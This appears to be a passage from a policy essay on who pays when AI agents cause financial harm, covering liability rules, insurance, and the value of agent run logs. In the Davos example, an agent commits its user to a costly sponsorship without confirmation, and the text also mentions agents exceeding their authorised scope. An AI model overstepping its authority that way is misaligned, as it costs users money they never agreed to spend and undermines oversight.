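Card rules already make banks refund many unauthorised payments before anyone has worked out who was to blame. Since October 2024, Britain has also required refunds for people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank normally has to repay up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money contributes half, regardless of which bank was more careless. But this scheme covers only fraud, so it wouldn't help if an agent mixed up two account numbers.

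Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. The EU's Product Liability Directive applies it to defective software but doesn't cover purely financial losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that US courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. Victims there may therefore have to prove negligence.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that built, changed or only used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the AI, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). That rules out an excuse like the one Air Canada tried, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

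Proposals to go further disagree about who should be liable. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider registering every agent to a person or company that would be responsible for everything it did. They point out that the law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control, and that even strict product liability has exceptions for this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out an argument for making it a crime to develop an agent that causes large-scale harm to society, even without proof of intent or negligence. It compares such an agent to a chemical that leaks into a river.

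Yao would impose strict liability on developers only when an agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own. If the agent pursues the user's goal by bad means, Yao would ask who controlled those means. In one of Yao's examples, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such a deal without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

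Yao's rule gives a sensible result here, but it still requires inspection, because a court would have to read the agent's log to decide whether the agent had changed its goal or only chosen a bad route. A liability rule removes the need for inspection only if it applies regardless of what the agent was doing.

### What insurers cover

Insurance can repay a victim quickly, if somebody sells it. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that never mention AI, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. (Trout works for a company that writes a standard for insuring agents, so it would benefit from the inspections they recommend.)

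Insurers have started to remove this accidental cover. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US policies, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that together they exclude injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) caused by the technology from general liability policies. Those policies don't normally cover a payment to the wrong account. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion matters more for payments because it is written for policies that cover professional mistakes.

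Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. In July, however, it was still unclear how many insurers were using the standard forms.

Other insurers are selling cover made for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US firms that use agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, says it covers losses that standard policies exclude. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, it pays for the firm's own losses and for other people's claims, for instance when an agent exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval. A firm making such a claim would presumably have to show what the agent was authorised to do and what it did.

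The start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would therefore inspect a client's agents as part of the insurance, without any law requiring it.

Mandatory insurance has led to private inspection before. In the early 20th century, US states made employers insure their workers against injury regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, because fewer injuries meant fewer claims. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers for a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

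### Why insurers want records

Suppose two firms each use an agent to make 1,000 transfers a year, each of $40,000. One firm's agent sends one transfer in 100,000 to the wrong account, so the firm's expected loss is $400 a year. The other firm's agent sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, so that firm's expected loss is $4,000. An insurer that can't tell the firms apart has to charge each about $2,200, plus its costs. The careful firm may decide not to buy insurance at that price. If so, the insurer is left with the careless firm and has to charge it more.

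*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much records of agents' runs could help in pricing the risk of losses. On 25,000 simulated tasks, pricing by product alone missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Adding the customer's details and the record of the run cut the error to $569. Much of this improvement was built in, because the researchers had calculated the losses from the same kind of information. On 5,000 real coding runs, their risk score rated a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There are no real claims histories for agents yet.

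Xu and colleagues also argue that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such. An insurer needs a defined job with limited permissions, such as paying approved invoices, so it can compare runs.

Insurers may not need a log of every run to set a price. Trout and colleagues suggest testing each client's agent regularly, including with deliberate attacks, because past claims will go out of date quickly. They think logs matter more after a loss. Insurers want to exclude losses that start in a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because one fault in such a model could affect thousands of clients at once. Without logs, an insurer often can't tell whether the model or the client's own software caused a loss, so it can't enforce that exclusion.

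### Harm that nobody reports, and owners nobody can find

Strict liability should give a provider a reason to find and fix faults itself, but only if enough victims claim. Suppose a fault costs 10,000 customers $30 each, or $300,000, and fixing it would cost $100,000. If everyone claims a refund, the provider will fix it. If only one customer in ten notices and claims, refunds cost $30,000 and leaving the fault alone is cheaper. A regulator with access to the provider's records could find the other 9,000 customers. Fines could also make up the difference, but the regulator would need some idea of how many victims had not claimed.

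A rule that pays every claimant also does nothing for people who never learn that an agent has copied their data.

Liability rules also need somebody to pay. An agent with its own crypto wallet can move money, but US law doesn't treat it as a person who can owe damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. If nobody can identify the owner, even the strictest liability rule won't compensate the victim. Hadfield and Koh discuss letting agents be sued in their own names and requiring them to hold assets that a court could seize. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Either approach would compensate victims only up to the amount set aside, and only if the agent's owner had followed the rules.

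A common fund could repay people harmed by AI agents whose owners can't be traced. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. A similar fund for agents wouldn't deter untraceable owners, though, and honest users would pay for it.

### A wrong $40,000 transfer

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder $40,000. The agent hires another company's sub-agent to find the builder's account number. The sub-agent returns the number of a different firm with a similar name, and the agent passes it to the user's bank, which sends the money. That firm empties the account and disappears.

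At first the user knows only that the builder hasn't been paid. Suppose full logs would show that the sub-agent picked the wrong firm, and that the agent's provider had switched off a check that would have caught the mistake. A court might put 70% of the blame on the sub-agent's provider and 30% on the agent's provider.

| | Fault, with full logs | Liability without fault for the agent's provider | Presumption against whoever fails to produce records |
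|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The sub-agent's provider pays $28,000 and the agent's provider $12,000 | The agent's provider pays $40,000, then tries to recover $28,000 from the sub-agent's provider | The same split as under fault if both produce their logs; otherwise, mainly the company that doesn't |
| **Who has a reason to keep records** | A company that expects its records to clear it | The agent's provider, to recover its money and catch false claims | Both providers, unless a company's records would prove it entirely to blame |
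| **What the user must prove** | Who was careless, and that this caused the loss | That the agent sent the money somewhere the user hadn't told it to | That the money probably went astray while these companies were handling it |

The bank probably pays nothing under any of these rules, because US payment law generally makes customers bear losses caused by someone they gave access to.

The fault rule divides the loss most accurately, but the user has to get both companies' logs and probably hire an expert to read them. If either log is missing, the user may recover nothing. The rule also gives companies a reason not to investigate their own mistakes closely. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. A fault rule therefore needs a separate legal duty to keep records.

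Liability without fault is much easier for the user, who doesn't need to know that the sub-agent exists. Somebody still has to establish what the user asked for, because a user who typed the wrong account number might blame the agent. The two providers also have to divide the loss, which they could do without logs by agreeing beforehand to split every wrong payment equally. But an agent that picks a sub-agent mid-task may get only standard terms that disclaim all liability. PYMNTS cites a law firm's warning that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, so they can't replace the user's claim.

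A presumption falls between the two. Yao supports one against whoever controlled the logging, and the EU's Product Liability Directive has a version for defective products. A presumption can work along a chain of companies, because the agent's provider has a reason to name the sub-agent's provider and show what it sent. But a company whose log would prove it entirely to blame loses nothing by deleting the log, since it owes $40,000 either way, so the law would need to add a penalty for the missing record itself.

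The rules can also be combined. The agent's provider could repay the user at once, and a presumption could then apply between the two providers. This would leave any dispute over the records to the companies that made them.

### What compulsory records would cost

Storing the transcript of a two-minute shopping run costs almost nothing. The larger costs come from changing software so that records from different tools fit together, protecting the personal data in them, answering requests and paying auditors. AIUC-1, the standard from Trout's company, requires new tests every quarter and itself changes quarterly. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is more rigid and burdensome than the alternatives.

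Much of this cost is the same for a large company as for a small one. If compliance cost $50,000 a year, it would add $50 per customer for a start-up with 1,000 customers, but only five cents for a provider with a million. Requiring full records from everyone could therefore leave users with fewer providers. Liability without fault is also expensive for small companies, since a single $40,000 claim could bankrupt an uninsured start-up.

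The burden of keeping records would be easier to justify if it depended on what an agent can do. An agent that can send $40,000 could need a full transcript, while a short record and refunds for mistakes could be enough for one that buys shirts under a $50 cap. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify a full technical investigation, but they want the logs to be available for those that are.

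Companies may also keep records just for show. A provider could store millions of "policy check passed" entries without recording what each check covered, and an auditor who only confirmed that the entries existed would approve them. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance services, and say that few if any are accredited by the national body.

They contrast asking whether a car has brakes with measuring how far it takes to stop. Applying METR's random sampling to disputed payments would similarly test how well the records work, not just whether they exist.
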